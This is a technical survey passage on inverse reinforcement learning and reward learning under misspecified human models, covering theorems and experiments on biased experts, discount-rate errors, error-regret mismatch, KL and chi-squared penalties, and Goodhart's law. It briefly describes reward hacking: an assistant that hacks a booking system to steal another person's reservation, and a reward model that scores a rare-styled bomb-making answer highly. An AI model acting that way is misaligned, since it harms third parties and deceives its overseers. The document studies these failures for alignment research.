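Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of IRL on Alice's choices. One assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the first version assigned a very high probability to $R$ being smaller than the cost of the work, which would mean that Alice did not care about the paper. A program acting on that estimate would have had no reason to help her finish. When she did finish, the estimate returned roughly to its starting value, because the method now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second version never assigned a high probability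 to her not caring.

Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A method that infers a love of boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A method that infers the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors in its model of the plan would make it less accurate than the first. The available data also tends to hide such plans, since internet companies have many short records of different people but few that are long enough to include the exam or job a person was studying for.

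A model that is closer to the real mechanism does not always predict better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the correct model to predict better in the end, because details of behaviour reveal the goal. A person who studies for an exam, for example, studies differently from one who enjoys studying. But they point to language modelling, where programs that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words had predicted the next word better than programs built on grammatical structure.

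### Simulated experts with known biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) measured how much true reward a learner loses through such mistakes. The researchers simulated the experts, so they knew what each one was pursuing. The experts moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and they sometimes slipped sideways when they moved.

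Five of the experts were biased, and two of these were hyperbolic discounters. The naive discounter sets out for a large reward, passes a small one on the way and stops there. The sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it. The myopic expert plans only a few steps ahead and may never notice the best reward. The overconfident expert underestimates the risk of slipping and walks close to penalties, while the underconfident one makes needless detours. Shah and colleagues added an optimal expert, and then a noisy version of each of the six.

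The learner used a neural network that imitates planning. In one version the researchers trained the network to plan like an optimal expert, and in another like a Boltzmann-rational one. Two other versions were designed to learn how the expert planned. One learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other, given no rewards, started from an optimal planner and adjusted the planner and the rewards together. In every case the researchers computed the best plan for the inferred reward and recorded how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

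| Expert | Assumes optimal | Assumes Boltzmann | Learns planner from known rewards | Adjusts an optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
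| Noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Myopic, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The biases alone did little damage. A learner that assumed an optimal expert earned 86.4% after watching the naive discounter and 87.3% after watching an expert who really was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the learner only needs to find the best square. If the expert eventually gets there, the learner can go there and stay, even if it has misjudged everything else. Noise was far more harmful. The same learner earned 8.5% after watching the noisy expert who had no other bias, presumably because a method that assumes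 perfect choices has to treat each mistake as deliberate.

Learning how the expert plans gave better results on average than assuming it, but it still requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can ignore the reward and always act as observed. An expert who maximises a reward also behaves identically to one who minimises its negative. When Shah and colleagues stopped the version that knew no rewards from starting with the assumption that the expert was optimal, its average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

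The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the expert was optimal, a learner that assumed so and used an exact planner earned 98.1%, against 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that switching to a neural network loses more than learning the bias gains. Their results show this for all six experts without noise. Over all twelve experts, the exact planner averaged only 71.9% because it failed on most of the noisy ones.

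### Biased choices can reveal more than rational ones

A learner that models an expert's bias correctly can infer the reward better than it would from a rational expert. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated experts with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, loss aversion, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. They gave the learner the correct model of each expert and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward after watching. In small random problems, every kind except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational expert.

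They found the same in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the learner had to choose between four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward was, so the learner found out almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver gave the learner about as much information as narrowing the four candidates down to two.

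A Boltzmann-rational expert's choices show how much better one option is than another, while a rational expert's choices show only which option is best. Chan and colleagues proved that, for any number of candidate rewards, there are problems in which Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward exactly and rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

The advantage disappears when the method has the wrong model of the expert. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased expert as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the learner's initial beliefs. In one of their grids, a short-sighted expert walks to a nearby reward because the larger one is too far away to notice. A method that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In many cases, though, it was enough to know the kind of bias without knowing its strength.

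This sounds more alarming than the results of Shah and colleagues, but Chan and colleagues mostly scored the learner's beliefs about the reward, while Shah and colleagues scored the true return of a plan based on the inferred reward. The driving test shows how much these scores can differ. When a standard IRL algorithm learned from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, its estimate had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true reward, where 1 would mean the same direction. Planning with that estimate still gave a normalised return of 0.856. The estimate from the three-step driver had a cosine similarity of 0.999 and gave a return of 0.939.

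### Which errors each model tolerates

Simulations test only the biases that researchers choose to include. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) instead derives exactly which departures from its assumptions each standard behavioural model can tolerate. In the paper, the learner's assumed rule $f$ is robust to the expert's actual rule $g$ if every reward $\hat R$ that fits the behaviour, meaning that $f(\hat R) = g(R^\star)$, is equivalent to the true reward $R^\star$. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order.

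Even by the weaker standard, the assumption of an optimal expert is not robust to any departure from optimal behaviour. The Boltzmann model is much more robust, because it leads to the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the expert takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A learner using the Boltzmann model wrongly infers that the third action is better than the second, but still ranks the first highest. Alice does not meet the condition, because her usual choice on each of the first eight days is the wrong one.

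Ranking all policies correctly is harder. The ranking is still right if the Boltzmann model has only the value of $\beta$ wrong, or if the MCE model has only the weight on entropy wrong, but no other errors are safe. These two are harmless because they only rescale the inferred reward. A method that assumes $\beta = 1$ for an expert whose real value is 2 infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies in the same way.

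None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for the discount rate because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. But their test had only two outcomes, equivalent or not, and they wrote that a nearly correct rate would "presumably" give a nearly correct ranking.

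### Small errors with large effects

That expectation was wrong in the worst case. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) repeated the analysis with the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. A model $f$ is now $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

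Their general theorem covers every model that, when it is correct, determines the ranking of policies. This includes the Boltzmann and MCE models. Such an $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to a different rule $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for some } t \text{ that moves every reward by at most } \epsilon.$$

The expert has to behave exactly as the model predicts someone with slightly different aims would. Villin and colleagues needed a similar condition for their bound on transferred rewards. Skalse and Abate admit that the condition is hard to interpret, so they also examined some specific errors.

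One is a small error in the observed policy, which can come from a slightly wrong model or too little data. They proved that a model can withstand such errors only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition, and the Boltzmann and MCE models are both continuous. For example, with $\beta = 1$, an expert who prefers the first of two actions by 0.001 chooses it 50.025% of the time, and an expert with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. The two rewards are at the maximum distance from each other, but a tiny error in the observed policy is enough to make the learner mistake one for the other. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not help, because potential shaping can bring a small reward up to that size without changing behaviour.

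The result for the discount rate is just as strong. All three standard models are unaffected by potential shaping. A model with this property is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 if it assumes a discount rate that differs at all from the expert's. This holds in every environment where actions have some effect.

The traveller with two roads home shows how this happens. At the traveller's discount rate of 0.9, the direct road is worth 1 and the road past the inn 1.8, so a Boltzmann-rational traveller with $\beta = 1$ goes past the inn 69% of the time. Now suppose that the method assumes a discount rate of 0.95. It needs a reward that makes the inn road worth 0.8 more than the direct one at that rate. One such reward pays 1 for the direct road, −17.2 at the inn and 20 for getting home from there:

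- at the assumed rate, the inn road is worth $-17.2 + 0.95 \times 20 = 1.8$
- at the true rate, it is worth $-17.2 + 0.9 \times 20 = 0.8$

This reward fits the traveller's behaviour perfectly, but a learner that plans with the correct discount rate takes the direct road. A learner that plans with the wrong rate of 0.95 goes past the inn, as the traveller usually does. More generally, if a learner stays in the same environment as a Boltzmann-rational expert and keeps the method's wrong rate, the two errors cancel and it takes the expert's most frequent actions. The error causes harm when someone corrects the rate or treats the reward as a description of what the traveller wants. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with the second case.

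They proved a corresponding theorem for wrong transition probabilities, which applies even if the probabilities are wrong for only one action in one state. Suppose that on a grid, a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One expert gets 1 for any rightward step, straight or diagonal. Another gets −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. For leftward steps, each expert gets the negative of these amounts. A move to the right is worth 1 on average to both experts, so they behave identically, and a method that assumes moves never slip infers the same reward for both. But without slipping, the experts would prefer opposite directions, and their true rewards are at distance 1. The inferred reward must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them.

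### Conditions that keep the error in proportion

Two years earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of numbers $\theta$, which might include the value of reaching a goal, and the method picks the $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^\star$, and the error in the model of the expert by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is zero when the model gives the expert's exact action probabilities and grows as its predictions get worse.

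For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is an expert whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, and who is most likely to take exactly the demonstrated actions, but for whom the squared error is more than half of the largest possible value. The proof constructs this expert by adding narrow spikes of probability around the demonstrated actions. In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1 and actually prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. If the only demonstration falls in that interval, the method infers a preference for high numbers.

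Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the expert's bias has to sit exactly on the recorded actions. They therefore looked for conditions that exclude it. The main one is strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a curve in $\theta$ with a single peak, bending downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises, it must not become more attractive again later. Under this condition, and if the data single out one reward,

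$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\|_2^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot \mid s;\theta^\star)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^\star)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the expert's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the model of it, and the average on the right is over the states the expert visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the squared error.

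With unlimited data, $\tilde\theta$ maximises the model's average log-probability, so moving from there to $\theta^\star$ lowers that average by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\|^2$. The drop is at most the KL divergence, because no model predicts the expert's actions better on average than the expert's own probabilities do. This version of the argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, which developers can examine without knowing how the expert really chooses.

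For an expert with the wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^\star)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^\star|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^\star$ are the discount rates of the model and the expert. They give a similar bound for an expert with wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities. These formulas are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the first one allows a divergence of 500. It shows that the error shrinks as the rates get closer, but says little about its size.

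Not every natural policy is log-concave. Hong and colleagues found a nine-cell grid where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. So they ran experiments to see whether ordinary biases cause problems for reward inference.

The first experiments used three small grids. The expert could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer "waypoint" worth 1, with lava squares along the way that trapped it if it slipped into them. The method had to infer the goal's value. Some experts underestimated their chance of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases the error in the inferred value grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

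They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The method had to infer where the pad was. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and another had not finished learning the game. Again, small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated it as the true expert. They then gradually changed the method's model of the expert from a nearly perfect player to the imitation. The method inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model got closer to the imitation, with no sign of a sudden large error.

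These tests are encouraging but narrow. Each had a single unknown number. In the test with human data, the model moved directly towards the policy it was supposed to match, but researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour do not know which direction to move it.

### Why both results are true

The two pairs of theorems are compatible because they allow different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow all rewards, including those that differ only by potential shaping under the method's assumptions. Shaping does not change the predicted behaviour, so the curve in Hong and colleagues' argument is flat along those directions, which makes $c$ zero and the bound infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring a positive $c$ and a single best reward.

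In the traveller example, suppose the method is given the rewards for the direct road (1) and the inn (0), and only has to infer the reward for getting home from the inn. With the wrong discount rate of 0.95, it solves $0.95x = 1.8$ and gets about 1.89 instead of 2. An error of 0.05 in the discount rate therefore changes the inferred reward by about 5%. At the true rate, the inn road is then worth 1.71, which is still more than 1, so the learner correctly takes the inn road.

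Limiting the size of rewards also helps. If the only known reward is 1 for the direct road, a reward function that fits the data reverses the traveller's preference when the reward for getting home is above $0.8/0.05 = 16$. With a discount rate that is wrong by only 0.001, the reward for getting home would have to be above 800. Nearly correct assumptions can therefore still produce a badly wrong reward function, but in this example only with huge rewards that almost cancel, which a method that favours small rewards would avoid.

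The papers also measure error differently. Two rewards that prefer opposite actions by 0.001 are almost the same under Hong and colleagues' measure, but the STARC distance between them is as large as possible. Skalse and Abate object to the simpler measure for this reason. They also point out that the data rarely determine a single reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

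Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards may remove some of their negative results. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward. This is easy to ensure for a lander whose only unknown is the position of the pad, but much harder for someone's preferences about how to live. Skalse and Abate doubt that IRL can reliably recover such preferences from behaviour alone.

### Biased feedback and experts who are still learning

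The same question arises when people rate a program's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) listed biased ratings as one way an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on another person's reservation. The user sees only that they have a table, and approves. Someone with an addiction may also give high ratings to answers that feed it, even though they want to be free of it.

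A common proposal is to keep the system uncertain about the reward instead of settling on one estimate. Dragan recommended this for features that the training data do not settle, such as whether a lot of persuasion is as welcome as a little. She did not think it would correct for bias: "If your feedback is systematically biased you'll infer very bad, wrong things". In the case of Alice, likewise, the method that ignored procrastination tracked its uncertainty and still became confident of the wrong answer.

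A good fit to the data does not show that the model of the expert is right, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method for the MCE model and notes that this model can explain any policy that takes every action some of the time. The method therefore always finds a reward, whether or not the expert chooses as the model assumes. If the model is right, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities can serve as the reward for comparing policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. The paper's error bounds cover mistakes in estimating the policy and its values, but not an expert who chooses in some other way.

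Another approach is to infer what the expert believes. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) consider an observer watching a friend play several slot machines. The friend is still learning which machine pays best, so an early choice may reflect a mistaken belief. The observer sees the choices but not the winnings, and tries to estimate how much better the friend currently thinks one machine is than another.

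The method assumes that the friend plays each machine with a probability that depends on the machine's estimated payout and the estimate's uncertainty. The observer can calculate the uncertainty from the number of times the friend has played each machine, given the friend's initial uncertainty and how much the payouts vary. The observer then inverts the formula to calculate the differences in estimated payout from the probabilities.

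This works well only while the friend is still exploring. In one version of the formula, mistaking a probability of 0.300 for 0.301 shifts the result by 0.003 units of uncertainty, but mistaking 0.001 for 0.002 shifts it by about 0.2. Once the friend has settled on a favourite machine, their choices reveal very little about the other machines.

Petriconi and colleagues also allow for a friend who does not follow the assumed rule exactly. Their error bound then includes a term for the mismatch, so a small departure from the rule adds limited error. They tested the method on simulated players.

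## A reward that fits the data and still produces a bad policy

One way to test a learned reward is to measure its average error on data like its training data. A low average error does not guarantee that a policy trained on the reward will do well. The average weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data, but a policy that maximises the reward may spend its time in quite different situations.

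Suppose a delivery driver can choose among many routes. One goes through a tunnel that floods and has a true reward of 0, while the others have true rewards between 0.5 and 0.9. The tunnel appears in one of the 1,000 records. A learned reward is correct for every other route but gives the tunnel a reward of 1, so its average error on the records is only 0.001. A learner that maximises this learned reward takes the tunnel every time and gets the worst possible return.

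In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call it an error-regret mismatch when a learned reward has low error on the training data but its optimal policy has high regret.

### How small the error has to be

Fluri and colleagues worked out which data rule out a mismatch. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The error of a learned reward $\hat R$ is its average distance from the true reward $R$, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards:

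$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range } R}\right] \le \epsilon$$

Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The distribution $D$ is safe if every learned reward with error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to regret below some limit $L$.

If the data include every action in every state, however rarely, then $D$ is safe for some positive $\epsilon$. It is enough that

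$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where range $J$ is the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies.

The rarest action matters because, if its share of the data is $d$, an average error of $\epsilon$ allows an error of up to $\epsilon/d$ on that action. Over a whole run, the return of any policy can then be wrong by at most $\epsilon \cdot \text{range } R / (d(1-\gamma))$. The learner compares two returns, so it can lose at most twice this amount, which gives the formula with 2 in place of $\sqrt 2$. Fluri and colleagues proved the sharper version and showed that it is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the best possible.

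In any large problem, the error must be tiny. With a million combinations of state and action, $\min D$ is at most one in a million, even if the data cover them all equally. To keep regret below 0.1, the formula then requires an error below about $7 \times 10^{-8}$. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri concludes that training a reward model to this accuracy could take infeasibly long.

### Building a bad case

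In practice, developers accept some fixed error $\epsilon$ in the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward within that error can still produce a policy with a regret of at least $L$ if such a policy exists and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data.

We can construct one by taking such a policy and raising the reward of everything it does to the highest true reward, leaving all other rewards correct. The average error stays below $\epsilon$ because the changes affect so little of the data. The bad policy now earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward. The flooded tunnel is an example of this construction.

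Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 100 bad policies that have no state and action in common. Whatever data developers collect, the policies' shares of it add up to at most 1, so at least one has a share of 0.01 or less. If developers accept an error of 0.01, a learned reward can make that policy optimal. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will be rare in the training data, and a reward model can wrongly score answers in that style highly with almost no effect on its average error.

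Fluri and colleagues also found a set of linear inequalities that test exactly whether a distribution is safe for learners with no penalty on their behaviour. Calculating the inequalities requires the true reward, so the test is useful only for theory and toy problems.

These theorems show that a bad reward function can fit the data, but not that a training method is likely to find one. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

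### What changes when the data are demonstrations

The problem is harder for IRL. The theorems above assume that the learned reward is close to the true reward on the training data, but an IRL method cannot ensure this because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Demonstrations also cover few states, because a competent expert avoids most bad states, and the bound gives no guarantee when $D(s,a)$ is zero for some action. The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore requires the demonstrations to cover all the states and actions that its calculation uses.

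*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies IRL from a fixed set of recordings, where the learner cannot try anything out. The method uses a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of lower-quality behaviour, and learns a model of the environment from both. It repeatedly raises the reward for behaviour in the recordings and lowers the reward for the learner's behaviour in the model. The learner therefore has little reason to enter situations that the recordings don't cover.

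For true rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that the learner's return, averaged per step, falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}\left[D_{\text{TV}}(T,\hat T)\right] + 2D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E) + 2D_{\text{TV}}(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E).$$

$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The first term is the error of the environment model $\hat T$ in the places the learner visits. The second is the distance between what the learner does in the model and what the expert does in the recordings. The third is the error from having few recordings.

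As with feature matching, this bound depends on how closely the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, and the learned reward does not appear in it. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also keeps the search for a policy close to the expert's states. In its experiments, the learner could still recover when the researchers replaced some of its actions with random ones.

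### Keeping the policy near a reference

Developers of language models usually limit how far training can change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model is trained on many such choices, and the language model is trained to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the language model's distribution over answers and that of a reference model, usually the model before this training.

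Fluri and colleagues proved that with a penalty like this, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the data cover everything, the error is small enough, and the reference is not already the best policy under the true reward and the penalty. But for any fixed error, a mismatch is still possible. The bad behaviour must be even rarer in the data, because the false reward has to outweigh the penalty as well. They also proved that a mismatch is possible in RLHF with a KL penalty, even when the training data come from the reference model. This can happen whenever the reference model gives some bad answer to every prompt a sufficiently low probability.

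A calculation shows how this can happen. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\big(\hat R(a)/\lambda\big).$$

Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose every acceptable answer has a true reward of 1. The reference model gives a harmful answer, with a true reward of 0, one time in a million. If the reward model scores that answer at 19.4 and all others correctly, the trained model gives the harmful answer 99% of the time, even though the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers is only about 0.00002.

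An error of 19.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 is extreme, so it matters how common such errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed, meaning large ones are extremely rare. Relaxing the penalty then leads to ever better results. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward without being any more useful than the reference model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared light-tailed, which suggests the worst case is not typical of those models. Kwa et al. warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

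A different penalty gives a stronger guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the states and actions of a base policy $\pi_b$. They measure how far a new policy departs from the base policy by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there:

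$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_b}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. If it improves the learned return by $g$ standard deviations, it improves the true return by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

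standard deviations, where both standard deviations are those of the rewards under the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $g = 0.9$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.375.

The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does something rare. For the model that gives the harmful answer 99% of the time, the KL divergence is about 14 and the $\chi^2$ divergence about 980,000.

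Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that limiting only how much the action probabilities change gives no such guarantee in tasks with many steps, because small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They compared the penalties in five simulated tasks, using rewards that left out or distorted part of the true goal. In the traffic task, for example, the reward was average speed, and without a penalty the agent blocked motorway on-ramps to keep the main road moving. The table shows true returns, where higher is better.

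| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the RLHF task, each answer is a single action, so the two ways of measuring the change are equivalent. The figures are for the best penalty weight in each case. Finding that weight requires the true reward, which a developer would not have.

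In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the learned one. In the example with $r = 0.8$, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to 0.46. They point out that the correlation does not restrict the reward in states the base policy never visits. When the base policy is an expert's, these include every state the expert avoids.

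### Mistaking a means for an end

The learned reward can also be wrong in states that appear often in the data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0
- an intermediate state, with a reward of −1
- a goal, with a reward of $M$

In each state the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ and leads to the intermediate state. Moving from there always leads to the goal, and after the goal the agent always returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step, without discounting.

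Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 10$. An agent that always moves spends an average of ten steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns $-1 + 10 = 9$ every 12 steps. This is the best possible average:

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.1 \times 9}{1.2} = 0.75$$

The reward in this example is inferred from comparisons rather than demonstrations. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A standard method assumes that the person judges each clip by the sum of its rewards. But people also care about where a clip ends, and may prefer one that ends in the intermediate state because the goal is next. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state to the sum. This value is the future reward the person expects from that state, relative to the average.

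They proved that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. The values here, up to a constant, are:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 7.5 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.25 |

Under the learned reward, an agent that always moves earns $(7.5 + 9.25)/12 \approx 1.40$ per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 7.5. The optimal policy for the learned reward is therefore to go to the intermediate state and stay there. This policy's true average reward is −1, the lowest possible, although the learned reward predicts the person's choices perfectly.

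Unlike potential shaping, the learned reward here adds the value of the intermediate state at every step and never subtracts it, so the agent can collect it forever.

Even slightly confusing reward with value can make the agent get stuck. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. The agent gets stuck when the weight on the value is above about 22% if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 10$, and above about 0.2% if $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 1000$. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any positive weight on the value, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

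This last theorem also applies to IRL because it does not depend on how the reward was learned. The theorem about comparisons does not directly apply. An IRL method with a correct model of the expert would reject the learned reward in the table, because an expert with that reward would stay in the intermediate state, but the expert in the demonstrations moves on.

A wrong behavioural model can bring the problem back. Suppose the expert plans far ahead and is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, but the method assumes the expert considers only the reward of the next state. In the intermediate state, the expert moves on 85% of the time because the goal's value is 1.75 higher, and the method infers that the goal's reward is 1.75 higher. In the common state, the expert tries to move 68% of the time, which corresponds to a preference of 0.75. The attempt succeeds only one time in ten, so the method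 infers that the intermediate state's reward is 7.5 higher than the common state's. This is exactly the learned reward in the table, and a learner that plans far ahead with it gets stuck.

A similar failure has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a reward learned from people, that climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They expect this kind of failure when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding steps towards them are easy to repeat. They acknowledge that a learned reward in a real task is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to include the value of the final state in the model of people's choices and learn rewards and values together.

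### Why the true return rises and then falls

Training on a wrong reward often raises the true return at first, but the true return can later fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

A policy can be represented by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. Each reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in the space of these lists in which the return rises fastest. The lists that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

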